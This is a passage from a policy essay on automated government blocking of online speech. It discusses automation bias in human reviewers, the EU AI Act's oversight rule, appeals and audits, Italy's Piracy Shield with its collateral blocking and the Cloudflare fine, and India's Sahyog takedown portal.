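Reviewing posts against a law is more like the task in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), where 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' emissions reports. The researchers had planted errors, and participants caught 82 per cent of the misspelled numbers and about 77 per cent of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. A moderator may likewise notice that the software has misread a word but miss that the law exempts quotation.

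Participants who had to enter the right value whenever they rejected the AI's figure rejected fewer figures. Nevada's plan for unemployment rulings creates the same incentive, because a referee who disagrees with the software has to rewrite the decision. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, although it was only 75 pence. People who were sceptical of AI found more of the errors.

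The most worrying result comes from an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI's suggested rating beside them. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. When the AI was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent, and that of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. In another medical experiment, Gaube and colleagues found that wrong advice reduced accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from a person or an AI. A ministry would therefore not solve the problem by having a junior official flag the posts instead of a machine.

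The pathology experts formed their own view before they saw the AI's, whereas the radiologists saw its rating from the start. That may explain part of the gap, but the tasks also differed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias varies with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. None of these experiments tested officials deciding whether to block speech, so their figures cannot be used as a censorship office's error rate. They do show that expertise alone does not prevent automation bias, and that a government should test its own reviewers before relying on them.

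### A queue of 109,400 posts

The detector with 99 per cent specificity, applied to 10 million posts a day, flags 9,500 unlawful posts and 99,900 lawful ones. Suppose the ministry blocks nothing until a person has reviewed it. A reviewer who works six hours and spends two minutes on each post handles 180 posts a day, so the ministry needs about 608 reviewers. At ten seconds a post, it needs about 51.

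Tonneau and colleagues assumed a wage of $20 an hour for English-language moderators and eight paid hours every day of the year. On those assumptions, the careful office costs about $36 million a year and the hasty one about $3 million, though both satisfy a law requiring a person to approve every block.

The benefit of paying reviewers depends on how many wrongly flagged posts they release. The table assumes that they never release an unlawful post by mistake.

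| False flags overturned | Lawful posts still blocked each day | Lawful share of all blocked posts | Share of all flags overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 69,930 | 88% | 27% |
| 90% | 9,990 | 51% | 82% |
| 99% | 999 | 10% | 90% |

Even if reviewers catch nine out of ten mistakes, more lawful posts than unlawful ones stay blocked. For 90 per cent of the blocks to be correct, reviewers would have to catch almost 99 per cent of the mistakes. Few people could do that all day, so human review cannot make up for a detector this inaccurate.

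The last column also shows how a ministry could mislead a parliament, or itself. Officials who leave 70 per cent of this detector's mistakes in place still overturn 27 per cent of all flags, which makes them sound vigilant.

A better detector would make careful review feasible. With 99.99 per cent specificity and the same sensitivity, it would flag only 10,499 posts a day, and 292 people could review them at ten minutes each. But about nine flags in ten would be right, and a reviewer who keeps agreeing with the machine may stop looking for its mistakes. If reviewers overturned only 30 per cent of this detector's mistakes, about 700 lawful posts a day would stay blocked.

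Moderators at large platforms reportedly handle 600 to 800 items a day, which leaves 36 to 48 seconds for each. That is enough time to read a short post and recognize a plain threat, but not to open the conversation, look up an unfamiliar phrase, check whether the author is quoting someone and read the exemption in the statute.

### Green's case against relying on overseers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, the American scholar Ben Green (2021) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. He thinks the policies can also do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. When critics object that an algorithm is inaccurate, the agency can answer that the algorithm only advises and a person decides.

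The same arrangement also shifts blame onto the reviewers. Suppose a ministry buys a poor classifier, gives its officials ten seconds a post and blocks a true report of police violence. The minister can then blame the official who clicked "approve", although that person controlled neither the software nor the schedule. Green argues that human oversight lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility in this way. In a comment to the *Financial Times*, he described overseers as "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (quoted in the Ford School's *In the Media*, 2025).

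Green would require the agency to first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the system only with approval.

Reviewers can do well at some tasks. Participants in *Bias in the Loop* caught most of the visible errors, and a ministry might find that its officials reliably notice when software has misread a quotation. Green's proposal would let an agency keep its reviewers if it had evidence that they provide good oversight. His argument is therefore much stronger against assuming that review works than against review that has passed a test.

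Tonneau and colleagues are more optimistic about human decisions. They recommend that AI select posts for human reviewers, who make the decisions, with training, clear guidelines and several independent reviews of each post to reduce mistakes. In their simulation, three people reviewed each tweet at a rate of 100 tweets an hour, and preventing 80 per cent of engagement with hateful English-language tweets cost about 1.3 per cent of Twitter's annual revenue. The simulation is good evidence that platforms can afford human review, but it assumes that reviewers correctly identify the hateful tweets they see, so it doesn't show whether they would resist a wrong suggestion from the AI.

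Democratic approval also protects speech less than Green might hope. A parliamentary majority that wants to silence its critics may approve a system for doing so. Against such a majority, an official who can refuse an order is a weak protection but still worth having. The answer to blame-shifting is to make the agency legally responsible for a wrongful block, whoever approved it, and to discipline reviewers only for breaking the review procedure.

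### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The best-known rule on human oversight of AI systems is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024, which requires companies to design "high-risk" systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Where appropriate, an overseer must be able to monitor the system, spot malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under the article, overseers should also be aware of automation bias.

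None of this requires a person to approve each decision. Dietrich (2024), in *AI-based removal of hate speech from digital social networks*, reads the article's powers as alternatives that depend on the application. EU lawmakers wrote a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, so it probably does not cover most state blocking systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including law enforcement and the administration of justice, but not moderating speech. A tool that helps a judge apply the law to a disputed post would probably count as high-risk. So might software that the police use to assess the reliability of evidence about the post's author. A ministry's classifier that blocks the post without a judge could fall outside the list, even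 though it is more dangerous to the speaker.

The European Commission can add uses to the list, but only within the eight areas and only if they pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. Dietrich argues that automated removal of hate speech belongs on the list because it threatens free expression. The European Parliament had proposed adding the systems that recommend posts on social media, but the final Act left them out.

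Article 14 was due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026, but amendments that year postponed this to December 2027. It does not cover blocking systems outside the list, so a speaker blocked by one has to rely on other law, such as the limited right to human intervention in the GDPR.

### Dietrich's doubts about checking each post

Dietrich, a philosopher at the University of Düsseldorf, asks whether anyone could oversee the automated removal of hate speech on large platforms. He rejects having people review every removal, because platforms delete millions of posts a day and tired reviewers under pressure approve whatever the software decides.

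Sending only the hard cases to people seems more practical, but the software would have to identify them. A program that misclassifies irony as hatred may also assign that label high confidence, so the post would never reach a reviewer. If people review only the cases that users complain about, they may miss those of users who distrust the process too much to complain.

That leaves monitoring after the fact, in which independent experts would regularly examine a random sample of removed posts together with users' complaints, look for typical errors, and require the platform to correct the system. Dietrich admits that this does not protect each speaker's rights, since a wrongly removed post may never come back. He defends it on the grounds that the alternatives are to close the platforms or to let hatred frighten vulnerable people into silence. He adds that random mistakes leave users with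 many other chances to speak, unlike traditional censorship, which targets particular people or opinions.

These arguments are about private platforms and apply poorly to a state. A ministry can screen for one offence instead of a hundred, or check only posts that users have reported, and most governments can afford 608 reviewers. The defence that mistakes are random also fails if the state is searching for insults to its ministers, because the errors will then fall mainly on people who write about ministers. Dietrich himself says that a biased system comes closer to traditional censorship.

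His point about hard cases still holds for state blocking. If a law lets software decide the "clear" cases on its own, someone must regularly check a random sample of the cases it classified as clear.

### Five seconds or eight days

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a person looked at a removed post. *HateBuffer* (2025) cites a report by X that software alone handled only 0.25 per cent of the posts flagged for hate speech. That figure does not measure how long the moderators looked at the rest.

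Bluesky, a smaller social network, publishes a log of its moderation labels, which can hide a post or put a warning on it. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) used more than 10 million of these labels from 2025 to infer where people were involved. They measured the time between a post's publication and its labeling, assuming that labels applied in large numbers within seconds were automatic and that delays of hours or days suggested human involvement.

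The median delay was 5.5 seconds for pornography, 8.4 days for rudeness and 10.8 days for threats. Bluesky's transparency report supports the inference, since it lists the labels for rudeness, threats and intolerance as applied by hand. The method is less reliable for individual posts. Software applied most nudity labels within seconds, but some took more than a month.

A long delay is evidence that a person was involved, but it is a poor measure of how well they reviewed the post. A reviewer may spend two seconds on a post that waited eight days in a queue. A government that wanted its system to look humane could also create the same delay by programming its software to wait.

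The researchers also judged a sample of 1,000 labelled posts themselves. They agreed that the post was harmful for 90.3 per cent of the mainly automatic labels and 75.5 per cent of the manual ones. The moderators had the harder categories, so this does not prove that software did better than people. Most of the posts labelled rude, intolerant or threatening were replies, which the researchers judged without seeing the original posts, and they often noted that they needed more context.

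Bluesky runs separate labelling services to comply with national authorities' demands. The services for Germany, Turkey and Brazil had issued only 115 labels in total, with delays ranging from days to nearly a year. Singh and colleagues conclude that these services respond to legal demands instead of searching for content. At that volume, a company could easily have a lawyer read every post.

### Making the review count

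FedScoop points out in an article on government AI that a person can formally satisfy a review requirement and still lack the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge the system. A blocking law should therefore regulate the conditions of human review as well as require it.

Reviewers should have as much time as the task requires. A ministry can find out how long that is by giving them posts that independent lawyers have already judged and seeing when extra time stops improving their decisions. The law should then cap the number of posts each reviewer handles. If more posts arrive than the staff can review, the surplus should stay up, except in the few emergencies that justify a temporary hold.

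Reviewers need to see what an ordinary reader would see, including the caption, the conversation and any linked article. A reviewer who sees only the post is likely to miss the same things as the software. Reviewers also need the text of the law and its exemptions.

Reviewers should also record their own decision before they see the machine's, which reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. It doesn't eliminate it, because the pathology experts formed their own view first and still sometimes abandoned a correct one. An explanation from the software helps only when checking it is easier than solving the problem alone. For example, reviewers can easily check a note that the third sentence threatens a named person, but a fluent paragraph on why the author is probably an extremist may persuade reviewers without helping them judge whether it is right.

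Releasing a post must be as easy as blocking it. If blocking takes one click but releasing requires a written justification, the extra work will keep lawful posts blocked. The reviewer needs authority to release a post without a superior's consent, and should not work for a ministry whose critics' posts are under review.

The authority should publish how often reviewers overturn the machine's decisions, separately for each offence and language. As the table shows, that rate means little unless outsiders also know how often the machine is wrong. Independent lawyers should therefore judge a random sample of flagged posts without knowing what the reviewers decided.

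The best direct test is to slip posts known to be lawful into the reviewers' queue, falsely flagged as violations. Tonneau and colleagues used a similar check when they hired people to label tweets. They inserted four items that clearly broke a rule into each batch of 2,500, and anyone who missed one had to redo the batch. Their check caught people who overlooked violations, but a state needs to catch reviewers who approve blocks they should refuse.

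If nine of the 180 posts a reviewer checks each day are lawful posts planted as tests, the tests take 18 minutes a day and produce 180 results in twenty working days. A reviewer who blocks 54 of those test posts is wrong on 30 per cent of lawful posts, give or take about seven points. The test posts should resemble the software's actual mistakes, or reviewers will learn to spot them. If a whole office fails the tests, the authority should suspend blocking until it has fixed the cause, which may well be the workload.

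### When the model is better than the reviewer

Better models make review harder to justify. Suppose that a model correctly judges 98 per cent of posts and a reviewer 90 per cent. If the reviewer makes every final decision independently, accuracy falls to 90 per cent. If the reviewer always agrees with the model, accuracy stays at 98 per cent but the review adds nothing. Green calls it an impossible task to oversee a system that an agency adopted because it outperforms people.

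A reviewer who is less accurate than the model can still protect speakers if the state may block a post only when both agree. Suppose that, out of 1,000 lawful posts, the model alone would block 20 and the reviewer alone 100. If they make their mistakes independently, both would block only two. But requiring agreement would also leave up about 118 of 1,000 unlawful posts, compared with 20 for the model alone. The rule therefore works well for insults to a minister, but it would leave far too many videos of child abuse online.

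As with two detectors, adding a human reviewer helps less if the reviewer and the model make the same mistakes. If the reviewer sees the model's answer and usually follows it, nearly all of the 20 wrongful blocks will remain. Before paying for human review of every post, the state should test on a sample whether its reviewers catch the model's mistakes.

If reviewers do not really check the machine's decisions, having a person review every item has no value as a check on accuracy. The case for human review then rests on the moral claim that a speaker is owed a decision by someone who can answer for it. Someone who accepts that claim should still want reviewers to have time to form a view, because an official who approves a post every ten seconds cannot explain any of the decisions.

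People are still useful for other tasks, such as deciding cases where the law is unsettled and choosing how many wrongful blocks to tolerate. They can also notice when more and more of the targets are the government's critics, and refuse to continue or tell a court. A model may also detect this pattern if someone asks it to.

Auditors must also keep testing the model, even if it outperforms an ordinary reviewer. They do not have to match its speed. Three lawyers who spend an hour on one post, hear from its author and read the relevant judgments may see a mistake that both the model and a hurried official missed. A ministry with an excellent model could move most of its 608 reviewers to this work, provided they report to someone other than the minister.

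## Whether notice and appeal can repair a wrongful block

If human reviewers often approve whatever the software flags, a state might do better to let speakers point out wrongful blocks. Many people would accept automatic blocking if speakers could do this and the state quickly restored what it had wrongly blocked.

An appeal repairs a wrongful block only if the speaker finds out about the block, appeals, and wins while people still want to read the post. Suppose 80 per cent of wrongly blocked speakers find out, 20 per cent of those appeal, 75 per cent of those appeals succeed, and half of the successes come in time. Appeals then repair only 6 per cent of wrongful blocks (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.5). A government could still truthfully report that its appeal body corrects three out of four mistakes that reach it. Even if every share were 90 per cent, about a third of wrongful blocks would go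 unrepaired.

### Notice and reasons

A platform can notify the reporter the moment it removes her clip, because it knows which account posted it. An authority that blocks an IP address can't tell from the address alone whose websites it is blocking. It can look up the company that holds the address, but that company may have rented it to another, which may host websites for hundreds of customers. Notice then works only if the authority tells the first company at once and each company is required to pass the message on.

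Readers need notice too, and they are often the ones who tell the site's owner about the block. When a government blocks a domain name, a page like Belgium's scam warning can also explain who ordered the block and how to challenge it. When the block is by IP address, readers usually see only an error message, which looks like an ordinary technical fault.

The notice has to give reasons specific enough for the speaker to answer. A reporter cannot answer a notice that says only "terrorist propaganda". If it says that 15 seconds of her clip match a listed video, and that the exemption for news reporting did not apply because she does not work for a registered outlet, she can send in her contract with a newspaper. The notice should also say who asked for the block, since the speaker may know that a competitor or political opponent has made false complaints before.

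### A public list

A public list of blocked addresses helps people who never receive a notice. A hosting company with 50,000 addresses can automatically compare them with the list every night and warn its customers. Journalists and researchers can look for patterns that no single speaker would see, such as a rise in blocked opposition websites before an election.

A tool that lets people check web addresses one at a time is a poor substitute for notifying site owners, because an owner has to suspect a block before using it. It also doesn't let outsiders count the wrongful blocks.

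The best objection to publishing a list of illegal sites is that people could use it to find them. For child abuse material this is decisive, and only vetted auditors should see the full list. The objection is much weaker for political websites, whose readers mostly know the address already. For pirated football streams, the authority could publish the list after the match.

### Blocks that end by themselves

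An expiry date is the only safeguard that works for someone who never learns of the block. The block's length must fit the harm, and renewal must require fresh evidence, because blocks that software can renew without limit are permanent in practice.

How long each block lasts also determines how many are in force at once. An authority that blocks 20 addresses a day, each for one day, has about 20 blocked at any time. If each block lasts a year, it has about 7,300, and many of those addresses will have passed to new users.

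Expiry does much less for urgent speech, such as a call to protest this afternoon.

### An appeal that comes in time

The appeal body must be independent of whoever wanted the block, have access to the blocked material, and be able to order its return. Its deadline should depend on how long the speech stays useful. If an article would normally get 90 per cent of its readers on the first day, an appeal that succeeds on the tenth day can restore at most a tenth of its audience.

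The law also has to specify what happens if the appeal body misses its deadline. For most speech, the block should then end, as with the hold on attack footage. Appeals should be free, and readers should be able to bring them too, since the owner of a foreign website may not bother to appeal over losing a few visitors from one country.

Even a fast appeal requires the speaker to start the case, which the US Supreme Court did not allow in *Freedman*. A state could reduce this burden by letting the speaker object with a single click, after which the authority would have to prove its case from the beginning.

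### Audits and compensation

Random samples of blocks let outside auditors find mistakes that nobody appeals, but the findings should also help people outside the sample. If a block is wrong because hundreds of sites share the blocked address, the authority should recheck every block at the same hosting company instead of waiting for other site owners to complain.

Compensation can make an authority care about errors it would otherwise ignore. If a ministry owed the speaker €500 for each wrongly blocked post, a system that wrongly blocked 999 posts a day would cost it about €500,000 daily. The payment should be a fixed sum that requires no proof of loss, because few people will hire a lawyer over one post. If a private company asked for the block, it should pay.

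Compensation works best for commercial losses. A shop can estimate what it lost while its website was blocked, but nobody can put a value on the harm done when a block keeps voters from reading an article before an election. A government that fears the article may also be willing to spend €500 of public money to block it.

### How often people complain

According to Facebook's internal figures on Arabic, nearly half of the removals that users appealed were mistakes, which suggests that appeals can often succeed. But the figures cover only appeals to the platform itself.

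Complaints to a regulator seem to achieve much less. Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, told parliament in July 2026 that it had received about 170 complaints in 2025 alleging violations of the Digital Services Act. Most came from people who thought a platform had punished them disproportionately, given them no proper reasons, made its complaint system hard to reach, or ignored a settlement body's decision. All the platforms were based outside Italy, so AGCOM could only assess the complaints and forward eligible ones to the regulator in the platform's home country. Almost none of the complaints produced a significant result.

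AGCOM also runs its own blocking system, where the figures are even lower. In *Cloudflare shows it wants to stop piracy*, Biondi reports that Massimiliano Capitanio, an AGCOM commissioner, said about 60,000 blocking orders had led to only two complaints. AGCOM rejected one, and the other ended with a penalty against someone involved in piracy. Capitanio argued that there would be thousands of complaints if the system were really cutting off innocent people.

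### Thirty minutes to block a football stream

Italy's Piracy Shield began operating in February 2024 to stop illegal broadcasts of live football. Both chambers of parliament had unanimously passed the law behind it. SP Tech, a company closely associated with an intellectual property law firm, donated the software.

AGCOM first issues an urgent order about a broadcast, without hearing the other side. Rightsholders, such as the football league or a television company, can then add more domain names and IP addresses through the platform. They upload evidence of the illegal stream, and every internet provider has 30 minutes to block the listed names and addresses.

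Nobody at AGCOM or the provider assesses the claim first. According to Italy's reply to EU officials, published in the European Commission's *Comunicazione della Commissione* (2025), the software automatically approves a report after checking that it is complete and that the address is not on a list of protected ones, such as government websites. AGCOM considers the merits only if someone complains.

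A person may have watched the stream and judged it, but that person works for the rightsholder, which wants the block. If the rightsholder also uses software to find and report streams, the block is fully automated.

### Rebuilding the secret list

AGCOM does not publish the list of blocked addresses and has reportedly refused several formal requests for it. Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, a team led by researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, started their study *90th Minute* (2025) from a list leaked on the code-sharing site GitHub. The list's anonymous publisher described the data as randomly generated.

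The researchers tested that statement against two websites where anyone can look up a single address, one run by AGCOM and the other by Infotech, an Italian internet provider. They checked the first 7,624 IP addresses by hand on AGCOM's site. The status and dates matched except for a few blocks that AGCOM had since lifted, so they used Infotech's site for the rest. The leaked list was genuine and covered more than 99 per cent of the IP addresses then blocked.

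Between 2 February 2024 and 4 June 2025, rightsholders submitted 3,782 requests, more than two-thirds of them at weekends. They had 10,918 IP addresses blocked, and 98.6 per cent of those were still blocked at the end of the period, but 55.8 per cent of the blocked domain names had been unblocked. The researchers think this was mainly because the system had reached its limit for domain names and AGCOM had to make room.

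To find sites blocked as a side effect, the researchers searched records covering hundreds of millions of domain names for sites that depended on a blocked address or name. They found 7,114 that were not on the platform's own list. Only 1,931 of these responded as working websites, and the researchers checked each one. They classified 617 as related to streaming and 510 as unrelated. They could not classify the other 804, which were often empty or closed to visitors.

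Blocks on 131 IP addresses affected 508 of the 510 sites. More than 400 of the sites were completely cut off from Italy, while in 72 cases the block affected only the site's email. The affected sites included those of hotels, restaurants and an Italian marketing company, as well as 19 Albanian websites that shared one address. A car mechanic, a nunnery and an accountant each had one of their two name servers blocked, so their sites still worked but would fail if the other server did.

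The figure of 510 is a minimum. The records covered about 80 per cent of main domains, and an extra search for subdomains included only those with recent security certificates. The researchers also could not count harm to services other than websites, such as databases that connect directly to an address. They could not tell what content had once been available at the 5,183 names that didn't respond.

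Affected domains stayed blocked for about 320 days on average. This may overstate how long a typical wrongful block lasts, because the historical data left out blocks that AGCOM had already lifted, which had no available end date. But many of the blocks counted were still in force, so they would last longer still.

Blocks that never expire also harm people who lease an address after it was blocked. The researchers found 453 addresses that were leased out only after the block, and 451 of them were still blocked. Nearly half of all the blocked addresses no longer responded, so blocking them probably protected no broadcast.

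AGCOM's first draft of the 2023 rules would have ended each block when the match ended. It dropped this time limit after most respondents to a public consultation objected that court-ordered blocks were permanent, that temporary ones would be harder to manage, and that the sites had already proved illegal. A later law lets AGCOM unblock addresses after six months, but Italy's reply links this to the system's capacity, not to whether the block is still justified. In France, where blocks on sports streams have always had a fixed duration, Sommese and colleagues found few complaints of collateral damage and thought the time limit was probably the reason.

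### Google Drive and a Portuguese host

Within its first month, Piracy Shield blocked a Cloudflare address, which made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy. Sommese and colleagues date this to 1 February 2024, probably by mistake, since their record of requests begins the next day.

The best-known error began at 18:56 on Saturday 19 October 2024, when a rightsholder reported drive.usercontent.google.com, an address that Google Drive and YouTube rely on. Both services stopped working in Italy for several hours, and some users still had trouble the next day because their systems had stored the blocked result. AGCOM later warned DAZN, a sports streaming service, over the mistaken report, according to Cronache della Campania's *Dazn warned by Agcom for causing Google Drive to be blocked* (2024).

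AGCOM lifted that block within hours because millions of people had noticed it. By contrast, a small hosting company in Portugal had rented an address that Piracy Shield had blocked in early February 2024, and in May its customers' services were disrupted for 16 days. The company noticed that emails to Italy were failing and asked its supplier for a new address, but it did not know about the block until the researchers contacted it.

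Sommese and colleagues write that the platform had no procedure for lifting blocks when it started, and that a legal change in October 2024 added one. The change became law on 7 October, before Google Drive was blocked. Italy replied that the right to complain dates back further, to rules AGCOM adopted in 2023. Google Drive was therefore restored quickly because it is well known, while the appeal procedure could have taken more than a week.

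Anyone with a sufficient interest can complain within five days of the block, and AGCOM's board must decide within ten days of the complaint. An owner who hears about the block from a customer three weeks later has missed the deadline. A company that leases the blocked address three months later is affected only after the deadline has passed. By comparison, the Digital Services Act gives users six months to complain to a platform.

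The authority tells site owners about a block if it can identify them. Visitors to a blocked domain name should see a page that mentions the right to complain, but most of the wrongly affected sites were blocked by IP address rather than by domain name. For a time, Piracy Shield blocked an address that Telecom Italia used to display that page.

AGCOM added a lookup tool in 2025, which helps owners who already suspect a block. Prado's *Live-Event Blocking at Scale*, a summary of a study Prado co-wrote, reports that many owners learn of a block only from users' complaints or failed emails. The researchers want AGCOM to stop blocking IP addresses, limit other blocks to the live event, notify owners immediately and publish the block list. They did not publish their own copy because they did not want to become its main distributor, which shows that the objection to public lists has some force.

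### The regulator's defence

Italy defends the 30-minute deadline by arguing that an illegal stream does most of its damage in its first half hour, a point it takes from a 2021 European Parliament resolution. Its reply also lists precautions. Rightsholders must explain in advance how they collect evidence, consult AGCOM in doubtful cases, and not report services that many websites share, such as cloud storage. They can withdraw a mistaken report within 24 hours.

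AGCOM also maintains that the addresses it targeted served only illegal streaming sites and posed no risk to lawful services, according to Brandspurng's *Italy Fines Cloudflare €14m As Company Defies Piracy Shield Over DNS Blocking* (2026). The confirmed errors in the study contradict this, but the 131 addresses behind nearly all of them are only about 1.2 per cent of those on the list. The rightsholders may therefore have chosen most of their targets correctly, though the study can't confirm that because it did not examine what each address was streaming when the block began.

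Capitanio's argument from the two complaints fails because a low number of complaints is no evidence that blocks are correct when people don't know about the blocks. Neither complaint led AGCOM to admit a mistake, but the researchers found 510 working websites that the system was affecting on one day. Hardly any of their owners can have complained.

The system has grown a lot since the study. By January 2026 it had blocked 65,000 domain names and 14,000 IP addresses, according to TorrentFreak's *Italy Fines Cloudflare €14 Million for Refusing to Block Pirate Sites*. Zazoom's *Piracy Shield come è cambiata la lotta alla pirateria online in Italia* (2026) reports more than 121,000 domain names and 20,000 IP addresses by October. If the share of harmful addresses has stayed the same, about 240 of them now affect unrelated sites, though nobody has repeated the measurement. The system's benefit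 is also doubtful, since AGCOM's data for roughly the first year showed no increase in viewing of legal services, according to TorrentFreak's *‘Piracy Shield’ Fails to Convert Pirates to Paying Subscribers, Data Suggest*.

### Cloudflare's fine

In February 2025, AGCOM ordered Cloudflare to block more than 15,000 domain names and IP addresses that rightsholders had reported. Cloudflare refused, and at the end of December AGCOM fined it €14,247,698.56, as heise online's *Cloudflare record fine* reports. Elisa Giomi, who had earlier called for the platform's suspension, was the only AGCOM commissioner to vote against the fine, according to Piracy Monitor's *Italy*.

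Nemeroff and Terrell set out Cloudflare's objections in *Standing up for the open Internet* (March 2026). They write that private companies decide what to block without a judge, site owners cannot object beforehand, and there is no effective redress afterwards. They also accuse AGCOM of obstructing a December 2025 court order to disclose the records behind the blocks. They say AGCOM offered only some of the records, for supervised inspection at its Naples office.

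Cloudflare is contesting a large fine and would have to pay for any filtering itself, so its account needs checking. Italy's reply confirms that nobody assesses reports before the block, and the Twente study confirms that mistakes last for months. Cloudflare's complaint about redress is right in practice, but owners have a formal right to complain and go to court.

Cloudflare and AGCOM also disagree about how large the fine can be. Cloudflare argues that the law limits it to 2 per cent of revenue in Italy, or about €140,000. AGCOM counts worldwide revenue, and its fine is below 2 per cent of that, according to TorrentFreak's *Cloudflare Challenges Legality of Italy’s “Piracy Shield”, Appeals €14 Million Fine*.

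The regional administrative court of Lazio dismissed Cloudflare's case in full in a judgment dated 24 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative court dismissed Cloudflare's appeal and confirmed EUR 14.25 million fine*. Cloudflare had argued, among other things, that AGCOM never verified the rightsholders' reports and did not weigh copyright against free expression. Punto Informatico's *Prima vittoria di AGCOM* reports that the court found Cloudflare's claims inadmissible, late or unfounded. Cloudflare said in July that it would appeal to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court. No ruling from the Council had been reported by early December.

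### From football to opinion

Piracy Shield is poor evidence of how often a state would wrongly remove political posts. An unauthorized broadcast of a match is usually easy to recognize, but people disagree about what counts as incitement. The Italian state also did not intend to silence the mechanic or the nuns, and most of the known mistakes in Italy come from shared IP addresses, which are not involved when a platform removes a single post.

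A government that blocked a news website by its IP address would also block the other sites at that address, as happened in Italy, whatever the reason for the block. The owners of those sites would have the same trouble finding out as the Italian owners did, especially if the government kept its list secret on grounds of national security.

When a post is wrongly removed from a platform, the platform can tell the user at once. She knows what she wrote and may care enough to appeal. The platform can also restore the post within seconds, so a good appeal system could repair many more mistakes than Piracy Shield does.

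But an appeal is harder when the dispute is over what someone's words mean. The Portuguese company could have proved its innocence by showing what was on its server, while a columnist accused of inciting hatred has to persuade someone that her words mean something else. If the government appoints that person, she may lose even when she is right. The answer may also come too late if her article is about a vote next Sunday, because under Italy's timetable she could wait ten days even if she complained on the day of the block.

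## Whether automation widens what states suppress

Supporters of human decisions predict that governments will block more speech with automation, because officials' working hours will no longer limit how much they can suppress. Appeals can correct mistaken blocks, but they don't address this increase. India, Indonesia, Russia and China have each automated part of the work of blocking.

An official who needs an hour for each block will target an opposition leader with two million followers and ignore a student with 300. If a block takes ten seconds, the student is worth blocking too. Faster blocking should therefore affect ordinary people a lot but make little difference to famous critics, whom a determined government would block anyway. It should also catch more small-time fraudsters, so more blocking is not bad in itself.

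The four countries have automated different steps.

| Country | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| India | Delivers orders and carries them out on Meta's platforms; Meta also restricts some posts without an order | Officers choose posts, judge them and decide; courts hear challenges |
| Indonesia | Searches for content, delivers orders and tracks deadlines | The ministry decides what to order removed |
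| Russia | Searches for content and filters traffic | Operators confirmed violations in 2022; their role in the newest filter is secret |
| China | Searches platforms and blocks much of what it finds | Officials set the rules; company moderators handle doubtful posts |

### India's Sahyog portal

India's Home Ministry launched the Sahyog portal in October 2024. According to a 2025 government answer in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, the portal automates sending notices to intermediaries. An officer in a ministry or police force still has to find each post and decide that it is unlawful.

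The government never published the portal's manual, but The Wire (2026) obtained a copy. The officer's request goes straight to the platform, or through the telecoms department to internet providers. A company can ask for more evidence or explain why it will not comply. Its answer goes back to the officer, who can accept it or insist. If the company still refuses, the officer can demand a formal explanation and then take action under the rule that removes companies' legal immunity for users' posts.

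The manual lists ministries, police agencies and companies as "stakeholders" but leaves out the person who wrote the post. Only these stakeholders can see the reasons for a removal, and nobody independent reviews the order. The Wire reported that a second manual, for state agencies, explains how to order the removal of many pages at once and how to upload a police complaint when a company does not comply.

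The older procedure under Section 69A was slower, but it was not independent either. A committee of senior officials considered each request and the platform could respond, but anyone who wanted an outside review had to go to court. Sahyog removed the committee's review, which was a weaker check than a judge's but required several people to look at the case.

### Three hours to comply

In February 2026 the Indian government amended its internet rules, as the law firm Freshfields describes in *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content*. Platforms now have three hours to carry out a removal order, down from 36. The amendments also require labels on realistic AI-generated media. Large platforms must ask users to declare such material and use technical tools to check their declarations. This pushes platforms to detect deepfakes automatically, which software still does poorly on compressed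 video.

Meta responded to the deadline by connecting its own systems to Sahyog. The News Minute reports that software now removes the posts that officers flag, and that nobody at Meta reviews them first. If the officer has read the post, the block is not fully automated, but there is no longer a second person who might have noticed the officer's mistake.

X's record gives a rough idea of how much difference that second person makes. LexisNexis' *X Corp challenges legality of ‘Sahyog’ portal takedown process before Karnataka HC* reports that X received 29,118 Indian removal requests in the first half of 2025 and complied with 26,641, leaving 8.5 per cent with which it did not comply. Between March and July 2026, the government flagged 298,000 web addresses on social media. If platforms had turned down the same share of those, about 25,000 would have stayed up. The real number is probably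 smaller, because X contests orders more readily than most companies, and some of X's refusals may have been wrong.

Meta, one of the world's richest companies, could afford to check the orders within the deadline, though it would be inconvenient. The 298,000 addresses average about 1,950 a day for all platforms together. At five minutes each, 27 people working six hours a day could review them, or perhaps a hundred to cover night shifts and busy days.

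Automation has since gone beyond carrying out government orders. The Wire, citing *The Hindu*, reported that India had joined a small group of countries where Facebook and Instagram restrict content automatically to comply with local law. Iyer (2026), in *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns*, writes that Meta is restricting Indian content without government orders at unprecedented rates. No official has judged those posts. If nobody at Meta has either, the blocks are fully automated, and the state can say it never asked for them.

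The government experienced this kind of error itself in July, when Meta briefly restricted a post by Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Meta's head of global affairs apologized to the IT minister and blamed an operational error, according to Manifest Media's *Meta apologises over temporary restriction on PM Modi's post* (2026). In August the government asked Meta to have people review its AI's removals, warning that keyword-based takedowns can remove legitimate posts, as Business Standard's *Need a human touch* (2026) reports. The request was sensible, but freelance journalists whose posts are removed can't expect the kind of apology the government received.

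### X Corp v. Union of India

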